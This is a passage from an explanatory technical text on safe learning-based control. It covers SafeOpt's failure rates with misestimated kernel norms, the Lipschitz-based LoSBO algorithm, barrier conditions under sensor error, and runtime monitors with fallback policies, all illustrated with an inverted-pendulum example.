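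Fiedler and colleagues first tested the habit of fixing β, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did in their pendulum experiment. They generated 100 random functions with norm 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. With β = 2, the function left its interval somewhere in 27 per cent of cases on average. The rate varied widely between functions, and the measurements covered only a quarter of the range on which the researchers checked the intervals. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, always with a valid Lipschitz bound:

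| How the algorithm set β | Runs that tried an unsafe setting |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| Formula with the true norm, 10 | 0 |
| Formula with a norm of 2.5 | 1,338 |

The formula was supposed to keep the failure rate below 1 per cent, but the rate was 13 per cent when the assumed norm was four times too small. This shows that the guarantee can fail by a wide margin, although the result comes from a single artificial function and does not predict failure rates on real machines.

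Choosing a very high bound to be safe slows or stops learning. In the earlier pendulum example, with β = 2, a measurement at a lean of 0.45 certified a lean of 0.5. If B_g is 5, β is at least 5, and the upper limit on the next lean after 0.5 rises to about 0.57. Repeating the measurement at 0.45 never brings that limit below the required 0.47, because the errors at the two leans are not perfectly correlated. The certified region has to grow in smaller steps, and Fiedler and colleagues warn that with a high enough bound it may not grow at all.

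Newer methods estimate the norm while the program runs. *PACSBO* (2024) does this but still assumes the unknown function belongs to the kernel's function space. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. It also reports an earlier finding that a function fitted to the data has a lower norm than the true function.

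Measurements alone can never rule out a higher norm. If a function fits the data, adding a ripple that is zero at every measured point gives another function that fits equally well, and a large enough ripple can make the norm as high as one likes. Any estimate of the norm must therefore assume that the function behaves similarly at unmeasured points.

### Safety from a Lipschitz bound alone

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, that doesn't need the norm for safety. It assumes a Lipschitz bound L on the performance function and a limit E on the measurement noise. After measuring performance y at setting x, it adds every setting x′ to the safe set for which

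y − E − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ threshold.

The true performance at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L times the distance from x, so every added setting is safe with certainty. The Gaussian process is used only to choose which safe setting to try next, so a bad kernel or β can make the search inefficient but not unsafe. Fiedler and colleagues report that LoSBO also performed better than SafeOpt with the correct formula on several classes of functions, though they have no proof that it explores fully.

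The same reasoning applies to the pendulum. From a lean of 0.45, the next lean is 0.225. If the noise is at most 0.01 and L_f is 1.2, the next lean from 0.5 is at most 0.235 + 1.2 × 1.7 × 0.05, or about 0.34. This passes the check and is lower than the Gaussian process's limit of 0.37. But if L_f is really 10, the next lean could be as high as 1.09.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that LoSBO's two bounds are also unknown, and that estimating a Lipschitz constant is about as hard as estimating a norm. Fiedler and colleagues reject estimating L from data when every failure has serious consequences, because each measurement would already have to be safe. They argue for LoSBO on the grounds that engineers can interpret its assumptions. For example, gravity's torque on a pendulum cannot change by more than mgl per radian, so upper limits on the weight and length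 bound that part of the slope. Friction, wear and contact are harder to bound, but an engineer can at least say what the bound means and look for effects that would exceed it.

Gaussian noise can also exceed the assumed limit E, because it has no maximum. If E is three standard deviations, about one measurement in 740 is too high by more than E. Over 1,000 measurements, the chance of at least one such error is 74 per cent. LoSBO never removes a setting from its safe set, so one bad measurement can leave an unsafe setting there permanently.

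### When the state estimate is wrong

The Gaussian process result that Berkenkamp and colleagues use requires a fully observable state. If the sensor is wrong, the program stores each measured outcome under the wrong state. An error of 0.01 in the recorded lean changes the predicted next lean by up to 0.012, and the reading of the next lean can be off by another 0.01. Random errors raise the noise level s. A constant bias is worse because more data does not average it out.

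Even with perfect knowledge of the dynamics, a controller that evaluates a barrier condition at the wrong state may choose an unsafe action. The method of Dean and colleagues, which Dawson and colleagues describe in their survey, adds a margin for this. Suppose that the barrier function changes at the rate a(x) + b(x)u, and that the estimate x̂ is within ε of the true state. For a single action u, a sufficient condition is

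a(x̂) + b(x̂)u + α(h(x̂)) + ε(L_a + L_α + L_b |u|) ≤ 0,

where L_a, L_b and L_α are the Lipschitz constants of a, b and α(h). The bracket covers the most that the first three terms could change between x̂ and x, so the original condition holds at the true state.

In a continuous-time pendulum with dx/dt = 0.2x + u, the lean x stays at or below 1 if the barrier function h = x − 1 stays at or below 0. With α(h) = h, the ordinary condition on the torque is u ≤ 1 − 1.2x̂, where x̂ is the measured lean. The tightened condition is u ≤ 1 − 1.2x̂ − 1.2ε, where ε is the assumed bound on the sensor error. If the sensor always reads 0.05 too low and the controller applies the largest torque allowed, the lean settles at 1.06 under the ordinary condition and at 1 under the tightened one with ε = 0.05. If the sensor reads 0.1 too low but the designer still assumes ε = 0.05, the lean settles at 1.06 even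 under the tightened condition.

In this example, the torque has the same effect at every lean angle, so L_b is zero. In other systems the effect depends on the state, and the required margin grows with the size of the action. If εL_b is larger than the size of b(x̂), a stronger action adds more to the required margin than it contributes toward meeting it, and there may be no action that satisfies the condition. The designer then needs a better sensor or a different barrier function. L_a and L_b depend on the dynamics, so they are also partly assumptions. When a neural network estimates the state from camera images, ε is an assumption about images that were not in the network's training data.

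### Monitors and fallback policies

While the system runs, a designer can also watch for signs that the assumptions are wrong. A monitor computes v at every step and switches to a fallback policy if v fails to fall as the certificate predicts.

The monitor should test whether v falls by the predicted amount, not just whether it falls. With the worn hinge, the lean goes from 0.104 to 0.102 to 0.101, so v keeps falling although the rod never becomes upright. Checking whether v halves would reveal the problem after one step. Sensor errors limit how strict this test can be. If each reading may be off by 0.01, the measured change in v may be off by 0.02, which can hide the predicted decrease at leans below 0.04.

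A monitor can also test L_f directly. Suppose it records the rod moving from 0.09 to 0.045 and later from 0.095 to 0.0915. The slope between these two steps is 9.3, but L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7 allow at most 2.04. This refutes the assumed L_f, even though v fell at both steps. Even if no such violation appears, L_f may still be wrong at states the system has not visited.

A monitor's main weakness is that it reacts only after a bad step. With the motor limited to ±1, no policy can recover the simplified pendulum from a lean of 5 or more. If an unexpected push takes it from 4.8 to 5.1, the monitor detects the rise in v too late to help. The designer can switch to the fallback policy earlier, but choosing a safe threshold again requires an assumption about the machine. For example, if the lean can never change by more than 0.4 in one step, switching whenever it exceeds 4.5 means that the fallback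 policy always takes over below 5.

The fallback policy also needs justification. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the current policy π_n as a backup during exploration, which is safe if the certificate for π_n is correct. But that certificate depends on L_f, so it is unreliable if the monitor has just detected that L_f is wrong. A car can often brake to a stop instead, which requires less knowledge of the dynamics than running the learned policy. An inverted pendulum falls when its motor is switched off, so it has no similar fallback.
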